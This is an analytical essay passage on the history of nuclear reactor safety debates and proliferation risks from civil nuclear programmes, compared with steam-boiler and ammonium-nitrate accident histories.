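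The first doubts came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts who reviewed each application. In 1965 its members worried that the thick steel vessel around a large core might burst and send fragments through the containment. The industry reacted angrily, and a spokesman for one vessel manufacturer said the possibility of massive failure had been "reduced to zero" (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). The AEC still tightened its guidelines for building and inspecting the vessels, and by 1968 the committee was largely satisfied with their reliability.

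Core melting was a harder problem. In the summer of 1966 the committee was reviewing two proposed reactors, Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York. It asked what would happen if their cores melted and got no satisfactory answer. Molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor, a possibility that became known as the "China syndrome". The fuel might also set off a steam explosion when it met water, or release gases that would explode. General Electric offered better emergency cooling for Dresden. Westinghouse proposed to put a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel at Indian Point, but did not regard it as a proven safeguard.

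The committee approved both plants and drafted a letter urging the AEC to find ways for a reactor to survive a melted core. The commissioners feared the letter's effect on the public and the industry, and asked the committee to hold it back while a task force studied the matter. William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen warned that such a group might write a report that was "too optimistic".

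The Ergen report, published in October 1967, expressed confidence in emergency cooling. But it accepted that if the cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that existing containments would hold. The molten core might breach them in a few hours to a few days. The report was the first official public admission of the problem, but the AEC's press release for it gave no hint of the contents.

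The finding made the safety of a large reactor depend more on preventing a meltdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large cooling pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and that the containment fails in one meltdown out of 100. The chance of a large release is one in 100 million a year. If the containment is certain to fail once the core melts, the chance rises to one in a million. To get back to the old figure, engineers would have to make emergency cooling a hundred times more reliable. The AEC therefore shifted its attention from containing a meltdown to preventing one.

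Nobody had shown how powerful a reactor could be before its containment became unreliable, and later accidents suggest that there is no single limit, since much depends on the containment building. At Three Mile Island, a large reactor, half the core melted but the containment held. The NRC's safety history, *No Undue Risk*, notes that the relatively small "Mark I" containments on many General Electric reactors proved vulnerable to burning gases. The reactors that melted at Fukushima had Mark I containments.

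### The emergency cooling tests

By 1967, the public's protection depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tried in a real accident. The AEC planned to test them in a small reactor in Idaho called LOFT, for Loss-of-Fluid Tests. In 1963 it had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it expected the main experiments to begin in late 1974. The contractor managed the work badly, and the AEC redesigned the reactor in 1967 so that it could test emergency cooling. The AEC also moved money to the breeder reactors it wanted to develop next. Its spending on the safety of ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million.

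In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four preliminary "semiscale" tests. They heated a model core with electricity, let its cooling water escape as if a pipe had broken, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so water that missed the core had fewer other ways to reach it. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. But nobody had predicted the result, and the AEC relied on the same kinds of calculation to judge full-sized systems. One of the scientists said they felt "pretty sure" they could flood a real core, but could not say by what margin.

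Researchers at Oak Ridge added to the doubts. They found that the metal tubes around the fuel became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F (about 1,370°C) or 35 minutes at 1,950°F (about 1,070°C), although manufacturers claimed the tubes would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). Brittle tubes could shatter and let the core collapse into a heap that water could not cool.

The AEC tried to keep the semiscale results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. Operators had to show that after a pipe break the tubes would stay below 2,300°F and no more than 1 per cent of the metal would react with water or steam. They also had to assume that emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing its coolant would never reach the core.

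Some plants could meet these limits only by running at lower power. The AEC estimated reductions of 7 or 8 per cent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida and 2 per cent at Indian Point 2. Lower power keeps the core cooler and leaves more room for error, but these utilities would give up a little of the capability they had gained by building larger reactors.

The argument continued despite the criteria. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, called them "operationally vague and meaningless", and some researchers at Oak Ridge privately shared its doubts about the temperature limit. After long hearings, the AEC adopted stricter rules in 1973. Some manufacturers redesigned their fuel, and one utility closed an old plant because upgrading it would have cost too much. The LOFT reactor finally ran its tests in the late 1970s and 1980s. Walker concludes that the technical problems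 proved solvable with time, money and effort. That seems fair, but the answers came after utilities had built many of the reactors.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who developed Normal Accident Theory, thought the difficulty had a more basic cause than late research. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after studying Three Mile Island, he classified technologies by two properties. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators can't readily see. He called it tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack in which to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such a system is bound to have a serious accident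 eventually.

He thought better management could not solve this, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite ways of working. In a complex system, operators need freedom to work out what is happening, since nobody could have written instructions for it. In a tightly coupled system, they need to follow a drill immediately and without debate. No organisation can fully do both. Extra safety equipment may not help either, because it adds parts that can interact.

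An accident at the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan fits the theory well. In October 1966, two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. Investigators took months to discover that two loose pieces of zirconium had blocked the flow of coolant. The designers had added the pieces to spread out molten fuel and so make a meltdown less dangerous, but had left them off the construction drawings. Fermi was an experimental breeder reactor of only about 65 megawatts, so complexity can cause an accident even in a small reactor. Emergency cooling was another safety measure that could cause harm, since cold water might crack an overheated steel vessel.

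The main reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. From the mid-1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres, aircraft carriers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. If Perrow was right, these should have had frequent disasters, but they had very few. The researchers found that the carriers had a way to avoid his dilemma. The crew followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when aircraft were landing, authority passed to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The organisations also trained constantly and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes.

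The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, which looked very reliable because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described a series of close calls, including some that safety systems had helped cause, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Perrow says that accidents will happen but not how often, so his claim is consistent with one meltdown in 100 years or one in 100,000. The Berkeley researchers showed that good organisations can make accidents rare, not that they can rule them out. A nuclear plant would also find it hard to copy their best example, the aircraft carrier. A carrier's crew lands aircraft day after day and learns from small errors, while reactor operators can practise for a meltdown only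 on a simulator, which can include only the failures that someone has thought of. Before 1970, for example, nobody would have programmed a simulator to send the emergency water out through the broken pipe.

### Small reactors

Smaller reactors might remove the problem if large size caused it. A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, and its makers intend to build most of it in a factory. In 2025 the NRC approved a design by NuScale, an American company, that makes 77 megawatts of electricity from 250 megawatts of heat. An hour after shutdown, the reactor would give off less than 3 megawatts of heat by the Way-Wigner formula. Each reactor sits in a steel containment in a pool of water, and the heat passes into the pool without pumps or outside power. The core and steam generators share one vessel, so the design has none of the large coolant pipes whose failure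 worried the AEC.

A smaller reactor also has more surface per megawatt through which to lose heat. With a tenth of the power and the same shape and power density, it has about a fifth of the surface area, or roughly twice as much per megawatt. Chinese engineers tested this kind of safety at full scale in 2023, on a gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay with two small reactors. They cut off the power to the cooling system while each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled down without any emergency system.

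Replacing a large reactor with small ones lowers total risk only if their low power makes releases less likely as well as smaller, for instance because their decay heat is too low to melt the fuel. Ten reactors of 100 megawatts produce as much electricity as one of 1,000. If each is as likely to have an accident as the large one, accidents will be ten times as frequent and a tenth as severe, so the expected harm will be the same. An earthquake or flood could also make ten reactors on one site fail together, causing much of the harm of the large reactor's worst accident.

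Small designs can also have unexpected interactions. In 2020 the NRC's reviewers were concerned about the boron that NuScale dissolves in its cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. During emergency cooling, water would boil, leave its boron behind and condense elsewhere as nearly pure water. If enough of that water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction might restart. NuScale changed the design to keep the water mixed. Small cores also lose more neutrons through their surfaces, and Lindsay Krall and colleagues calculated in 2022 that several designs would produce 2 to 30 times as much waste by volume as a large reactor for the same energy. NuScale disputed the figures for its own design.

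Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects mainly to how companies may use the extra safety of small reactors. Small reactors give up the economies of scale that led utilities to build large ones in the 1960s, so their makers look for savings elsewhere. They have asked for smaller emergency planning zones, fewer operators per reactor and less robust containments, arguing that an accident would be milder. Each request may be reasonable, but together they could use up much of the safety margin that low power provides. The makers do face pressure to cut costs. In November 2023, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled what would have been the company's first American plant, after the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

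## How far does a civil nuclear programme carry a state towards a weapon?

Accidents and waste come from running reactors, but proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons, also depends on what governments choose to do. A civil nuclear programme can give a state much of what it needs for a weapon, and many people expected nuclear weapons to spread along with reactors. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today about thirty countries run power reactors and nine have nuclear weapons.

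### Where the civil and military paths overlap

For most states the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The civil industry can produce both. Most reactors need uranium from an enrichment plant, and the same kind of plant can enrich uranium further. Reactors also make plutonium as they run. It stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until someone separates it in a reprocessing plant, which a few countries do to make new fuel. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have all enriched uranium both for weapons and for commercial reactors (IEER, 2005).

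A country that has only reactors is much further from a weapon than one that can also enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Most countries do neither, because a small nuclear industry can buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it.

Of all the parts of a civil nuclear programme, enrichment brings a state closest to a weapon. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for today's reactors is up to about 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent. Most of the work of getting from 0.7 to 90 per cent is done by the time the uranium reaches 5 per cent, even though the remaining gap is much larger.

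A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238. To reach 5 per cent uranium-235, an ideal plant would remove 860 of the uranium-238 atoms, leaving 7 uranium-235 atoms among 140. To reach 90 per cent, it would need to remove only about 132 more.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. The number of units needed per kilogram of product depends on the concentration of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste, and is the same for any type of enrichment machine. According to the physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, making a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 202 units from natural uranium, but only 58 from reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent. The other 144 units, or 71 per cent of the total, went into making the fuel. For fuel at 4.5 per cent,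 the share is about 69 per cent.

A country with reactor fuel is not 71 per cent of the way to a weapon, because it still needs an enrichment plant, which most buyers of fuel don't have. It also has to build the weapon, and do all this without other countries stopping it. Analysts use "breakout time" for how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon. NTI's *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial on non-proliferation, says this time matters only if a government has decided to seek a weapon.

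### Safeguards and the problem of scale

The main international barrier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, Article 4 guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing. A member may therefore lawfully build plants that could make fissile material, so long as it declares them and uses them for peaceful purposes.

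The IAEA's checks, which it calls safeguards, work partly like an audit. Operators record how much nuclear material enters a plant, how much leaves and how much remains, and inspectors verify the figures. They want to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one weapon, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

Auditing a reactor is fairly easy because its fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel, so the operator has to measure plutonium in liquids, powders and waste. These measurements are never exact, so the amount recorded never quite matches the amount measured. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is usually measurement error, but it could also hide a theft.

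The error tends to grow with the size of the plant. CNIC's *Data*, a review of Japan's plutonium stocks by a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, compares the small Tokai reprocessing plant with the much larger one at Rokkasho. Tokai separated 259 kilograms of plutonium in 2004, while Rokkasho's planned tests were to separate about 3.5 tonnes. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) puts Rokkasho's full capacity at up to 8,000 kilograms a year. If the measurements at each plant were off by 1 per cent, the errors would be:

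| Plant | Plutonium separated | Error of 1 per cent | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai, 2004 | 259 kg | 2.6 kg | 0.3 |
| Rokkasho, planned tests | 3,500 kg | 35 kg | 4.4 |
| Rokkasho, a full year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 10 |

Rokkasho's instruments would have to be about thirty times as accurate as Tokai's to keep the yearly error, in kilograms, the same.

Small errors can also build up over the years, as CNIC warns. If Tokai's errors were random, some would cancel out, and ten years of them would typically come to 2.6 × √10, or about 8 kilograms. If its instruments were wrong in the same direction every year, the total would be 26 kilograms. Persistent errors like this do happen. Japan had to correct its declared plutonium because the Tokai plant had not adequately measured what went into its waste, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in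 past, IAEA confirms* (2003). The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

Greenpeace claimed that someone could take tens of kilograms of plutonium a year from Rokkasho without inspectors noticing. The Japanese government replied that inspectors also rely on seals and surveillance. A thief would have to get past these too, so they couldn't necessarily take as much as the error in the accounts without being caught. Japan and the IAEA began discussing safeguards in 1988, long before the plant was due to open, when no model existed for a plant of this size (*Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*). They have run a laboratory on the site together since 2005. Japan also agreed with the United States to store its plutonium only when mixed with uranium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

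These measures make undetected theft harder, but they give weaker assurance than a balanced account of the material. Cameras and seals can show that nobody moved material by the routes they cover, but only measurement can show that all of it is still there. The arrangement has not yet been tested over years of full operation at Rokkasho. SRS Watch's *Japan's Efforts to Stockpile yet more Weapon-Usable Plutonium Suffers Setback* (2023) reports that the owner postponed the plant's completion again in December 2022, when it was already 25 years late.

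### Does civil nuclear power lead to weapons programmes?

Political scientists have studied this question statistically, and two of the best-known studies seem to conflict. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes. It found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

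Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked only at whether a country had a power reactor, leaving out research reactors and cooperation agreements. For each country-year, he recorded whether the country began to pursue a weapon in the following year, so Sweden in 1962 and Sweden in 1963 count as separate observations. The numbers of programmes below are calculated from his percentages.

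| Country-years, 1954–2000 | Number | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Miller found that countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than countries without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, countries with a nuclear energy programme were about two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme. But this difference depends on four cases, including Iran, where construction had stopped when the weapons programme began. Richer and more industrialised countries are also more likely to build reactors and more able to build weapons. After Miller allowed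 for this, an energy programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance, while industrial capacity multiplied them by seven.

Miller accepts that the small number of cases limits what his tests can detect. His results make it unlikely that power reactors are a major cause of weapons programmes, but they can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

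He thinks the effect is small because a power programme has political drawbacks for a government that wants a weapon. One is that foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies all watch a country that is building reactors. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries pursuing weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had a nuclear energy programme and 52 per cent of the time if it did not.

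Those analysts were not much more accurate about countries with nuclear energy than about others, though. They were right about 37 per cent of the weapons programmes in countries with nuclear energy and overestimated 48 per cent, compared with 33 and 15 per cent in other countries. A power programme seems to attract suspicion, and that may be enough for prevention, since the United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with nuclear energy was pursuing weapons, compared with 9 per cent for countries without it.

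The other drawback is that a country relying on imported fuel may lose part of its electricity supply if its suppliers impose sanctions. Taiwan was pursuing a weapon in the 1970s when the United States pressed it to stop. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said they had to give in, because nuclear plants would soon generate half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

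The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann measured peaceful nuclear help of every kind, while Miller measured power reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power without starting to build a reactor. A government gains knowledge from a training programme or a research reactor and loses little if the supplier withdraws, but it has far more to lose once its cities depend on nuclear electricity. Reverse causation may also explain some of Fuhrmann's association, since a government that already wants a weapon has good reason to seek peaceful help.

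### India and Iran

India got the plutonium for its first nuclear test from a research reactor. Canada supplied the reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India separated the plutonium from the spent fuel at its own plant and in May 1974 tested a device in what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann uses India as an example of civil nuclear aid that helped a weapons programme.

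After India's test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on the buyer accepting safeguards at all its nuclear sites, including any the buyer had built itself, and the Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. Much of the restraint that Miller found therefore came from governments reacting to cases like India's. His results describe civil nuclear power under these controls and would be a poor guide to civil nuclear power without them.

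Enrichment is the main concern in Iran's case. Work on its power reactor at Bushehr began in 1975 and stopped during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. By Miller's account, Iran started its weapons programme during that war. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran insists its aims have always been peaceful. Bushehr eventually opened with fuel that Russia supplies and takes back after use, so the reactor gave Iran no immediate need to enrich uranium. Iran enriched uranium anyway, citing its right to peaceful technology.

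A 2015 agreement limited Iran to 3.67 per cent enrichment, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018 and Iran later went far beyond the limit. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Going from that level to weapon-grade takes much less separative work than reaching it from reactor fuel. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and in February 2026 they began another war.

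The IAEA has not been able to verify the stockpile since the first attacks. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency could account for neither the 440.9 kilograms nor a further 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium in its confidential report of 13 November 2026. The IAEA said it could not confirm that Iran had diverted no material, which is different from finding that Iran has diverted some or is building a weapon. Iran says inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

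Iran fits both theories in part. Its civil programme gave it a public reason to build enrichment plants, which brought it close to weapon-grade material. The programme also attracted decades of inspections and sanctions, and Iran is not known to have built a weapon. Before the attacks of June 2025, inspectors worked in Iran almost every day. The attacks damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also led outsiders to lose their best source of information about what it still has. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant as recently as September 2026, but they have no access to the bombed enrichment sites, which matter far more.

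### Why so few states built weapons

Miller lists 28 countries that had power reactors or were building them before 2010 and never pursued a weapon. Since 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid, 17 countries have pursued a weapon and seven of them have succeeded. Four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

Scarce material explains part of this. A country that can neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel has no easy way to get material for a weapon, however many reactors it runs. But Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons. Japan clearly does not lack material. It had 9.3 tonnes of separated plutonium at home in 2014 and about 35 tonnes in France and Britain, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible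 terrorist target, experts say* (2014).

Treaties and inspections have a mixed record. In the 1960s Sweden hoped to make plutonium for weapons in its power reactors, but using American heavy water to do so would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. It then chose reactors that ran on American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. Iraq and North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but hid weapons work. American intelligence was slow to recognise Iraq's programme partly because analysts expected it to need a large foreign reactor, and Iraq turned to enrichment instead, which suggests that a state may find it easier to hide a weapons programme if it has no civil one.

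Alliances gave the United States further influence. South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up weapons programmes in the 1970s, had reason to fear losing American protection as well as nuclear fuel. Pressure was much less effective where the United States had other priorities. Washington imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them, and it never threatened France, which used its early power reactors to make plutonium for weapons.

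For most countries, lack of motive is probably the main explanation. Only four of Miller's 28 are known to have explored the idea of a weapon. The others gave no sign of wanting one, so pressure can't have stopped many of them. Pressure mattered most for a few governments, such as Taiwan's, that had the means and were tempted. The other explanations partly account for the lack of motive, because a country with a powerful ally, or with neighbours under inspection, has less reason to want a weapon.

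The number of nuclear-armed states rose slowly even as nuclear power grew enormously. But that count leaves out states that could build a weapon and haven't. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a country may gain some influence over others just by being able to build a weapon, though it faces many obstacles in doing so. If these states decided to build one, they could also finish sooner than a country starting from nothing.

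The restraints may be weakening too. Miller cites a 2017 count in which American companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. Russia had become the leading exporter. If Russia or China is less willing than the United States was to cut off a customer, dependence on imported fuel will do less to discourage weapons programmes.

### High-assay fuel

Some new reactor designs would also bring civil fuel closer to weapon-grade. NuScale's small reactor uses ordinary fuel, but many other designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. HALEU lets designers build smaller cores that run longer between refuellings. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, says these reactor projects would need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of it.

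International rules treat uranium as directly usable in weapons only when it is enriched to 20 per cent or more. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, *Science*, June 2024) argues that the practical limit is lower and that widespread use of this fuel (HALEU) could undermine existing controls. It proposes lowering the civil limit to 10 or 12 per cent.

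The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, disputed the article in an open letter. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the article unconvincing. They argued that regulators should weigh the proliferation risk against the reactors' benefits when setting the limit, and that a lower limit would do real damage to nuclear technology.

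In January 2025 Jill Hruby, who ran the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, announced plans for a National Academies study of the risk that reactor fuel could be used in a weapon. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), she said the risk depends on the type of reactor and the quantity, form and enrichment of the fuel.

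High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) could bring some states closer to a weapon even if nobody could make one from it directly, which is the question most of the public argument has been about. More of the separative work has already gone into HALEU than into ordinary fuel, so a state with a stock of it and its own enrichment plant could reach weapon-grade sooner, and inspectors would have less time to notice. This risk is much smaller for a state with no enrichment plant. A limit based only on enrichment level would treat both states the same, although the danger depends heavily on what other facilities each one has.

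## Did steam power, nitrogen chemistry and aviation follow the same pattern?

As nuclear power grew, serious accidents became rarer per reactor, but the worst ones became much worse. American steamboats had followed a similar pattern more than a century earlier. Synthetic fertiliser and air travel developed differently, and comparing them helps explain when a technology becomes safer with use.

### Steam

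James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt thought the danger of explosion too great. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines anyway.

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson argues in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software" (IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) that steam engines came into use before engineers understood them well. Engineers soon learned how steam behaved in an engine's cylinder, but not how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, yet explosions kept increasing. The engineers did not fully understand what they were guarding against. They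 had also expected operators to be careful, but many were poorly trained and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

The American Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions from 1816 to 1848, with 2,562 deaths. Travel was growing quickly, so the count alone doesn't show whether a journey was becoming more dangerous. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines explosion records for the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. The totals below are calculated from the paper's yearly figures.

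| Western river steamboats | 1825–29 | 1848–52 | 1856–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-miles travelled (millions) | 449 | 8,493 | 13,706 |
| Boiler explosions | 17 | 69 | 25 |
| Deaths from explosions | 88 | 899 | 402 |
| Deaths per explosion | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 196 | 106 | 29 |

Between the late 1820s and 1852, total steamboat deaths rose tenfold while deaths per mile nearly halved. Each explosion also killed more people, probably because the boats were larger and more crowded. Newspaper readers would have thought steamboats were becoming more dangerous, which was correct in terms of total harm.

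Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838. Boat owners paid inspectors $5 per inspection, which was the inspectors' only income, and the law did not say what they should look for. Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect. Under a second law, passed in 1852, the government paid for inspections. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they could license engineers. In the researchers' model, the explosion rate in 1853 would have been more than four times as high without the new law. By 1860 it would have been only 1.7 times as high, because boilers were improving anyway. For example, "doctor pumps" kept boilers supplied with water while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened.

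High pressure may have been less to blame for boiler injuries than Watt said. Langlois and colleagues point out that low-pressure boilers injured more people than high-pressure ones in the years before 1832. These are total injuries, not rates, but they suggest that poor materials and careless operation also mattered.

The 1852 law did not end the largest disasters. In April 1865 three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,500 of the 2,200 people on board died. The law also did not cover boilers on land, where typical pressures rose from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The society counts more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the 1880s and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, so a boiler had roughly a 1 in 500 chance of exploding each year.

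Insurers acted before most legislators did. They had to pay for explosions, so they had a good reason to find defects first. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sold Americans inspection and insurance together. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, reported around 1916 that inspectors had found nearly 1.7 million defects in ten years, about a tenth of them dangerous. Inspection took up about half of all premiums, and he wrote that it reduced losses. But Fitch was describing his own trade, and owners who bought insurance may already have been more careful. He also noted that factories were replacing three small boilers with one large one to save money, which probably increased the hazard in a way that inspection did not remove.

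Britain enforced high standards earlier than the United States. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson. The United States probably had more boilers, but hardly 27 times as many. One of that year's explosions killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and led engineers to write a common code for building boilers. ASME published the first edition in 1915, and 49 of the 50 states have since adopted parts of it by law. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* gives 127 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels in North America over ten years around the 1990s, or about 13 a year. The code explains only part of the decline, since electric motors had replaced most steam engines by then.

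### Nitrogen

Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants cannot use nitrogen as a gas. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to combine it with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃), from which factories make fertiliser. Carl Bosch developed the process for the chemical company BASF, which opened the first plant at Oppau in 1913. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that this fertiliser fed 48 per cent of the world's population. Vaclav Smil's earlier estimate was about 40 per cent. Both estimates depend on diets and food waste, so they don't show that nearly half of humanity would starve without the process.

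Factories can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, which they need to make explosives. Germany imported most of its nitrate from Chile until the British blockade stopped the supply in 1914. By May 1915 BASF had adapted its Oppau plant to make nitrate for munitions, and in 1917 it opened a larger one at Leuna. Without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would probably have run short of explosives well before 1918, although some of that nitrogen came from a rival process that made calcium cyanamide. Erisman and colleagues link Haber-Bosch nitrogen to 100 to 150 million deaths in the wars of the twentieth century. That is close to some estimates of all deaths in those wars, including those from hunger and disease, so it is better read as an upper limit.

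The accidents have been far less deadly than the wars. The worst involved ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of explosives.

| Accident | Amount in one place (tonnes) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Oppau, Germany, 1921 | 4,500, of which about a tenth exploded | 500 to 600 |
| Texas City, United States, 1947 | 2,300 on the first ship to explode | about 580 |
| West, Texas, United States, 2013 | about 30 exploded | 15 |
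| Beirut, Lebanon, 2020 | 2,750 | about 220 |

World production of synthetic ammonia grew more than a hundredfold between the Oppau explosion in 1921 and the Beirut explosion in 2020, from well under a million tonnes a year to more than 150 million. But the quantities of material in the two explosions were of a similar order of magnitude, and the one in Beirut killed fewer people. The worst case depended on the amount of material stored in one place and the number of people nearby.

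The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive mass, so the damaged area grows with the mass to the power of two-thirds. If the port of Beirut had divided its ammonium nitrate among ten equal stores, far apart, an explosion at one of them would have damaged about 22 per cent as much area (10^−2/3). As with small reactors, this smaller worst case would not necessarily have meant less expected damage. If each store were as likely to explode as the single large one, the expected damaged area would be about twice as great (10 × 0.22).

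Workers at Oppau used dynamite to break up caked fertiliser and had done so perhaps 20,000 times without an accident. Tests had also suggested that the mixture of ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate would not explode. BASF then changed how it dried the fertiliser, which probably left some of it richer in nitrate and easier to detonate. The earlier blasts were therefore little evidence that the new material was safe.

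Oppau's lessons also failed to reach the people who needed them. Manufacturers learned to handle ammonium nitrate more safely, but people at distant ports and warehouses could still repeat old mistakes. At Texas City, the ship's crew used steam to fight a fire in the hold because water would have spoiled the cargo, and the steam probably added heat. In Beirut, customs officials repeatedly asked for the ammonium nitrate to be removed, but it stayed in a warehouse for about six years.

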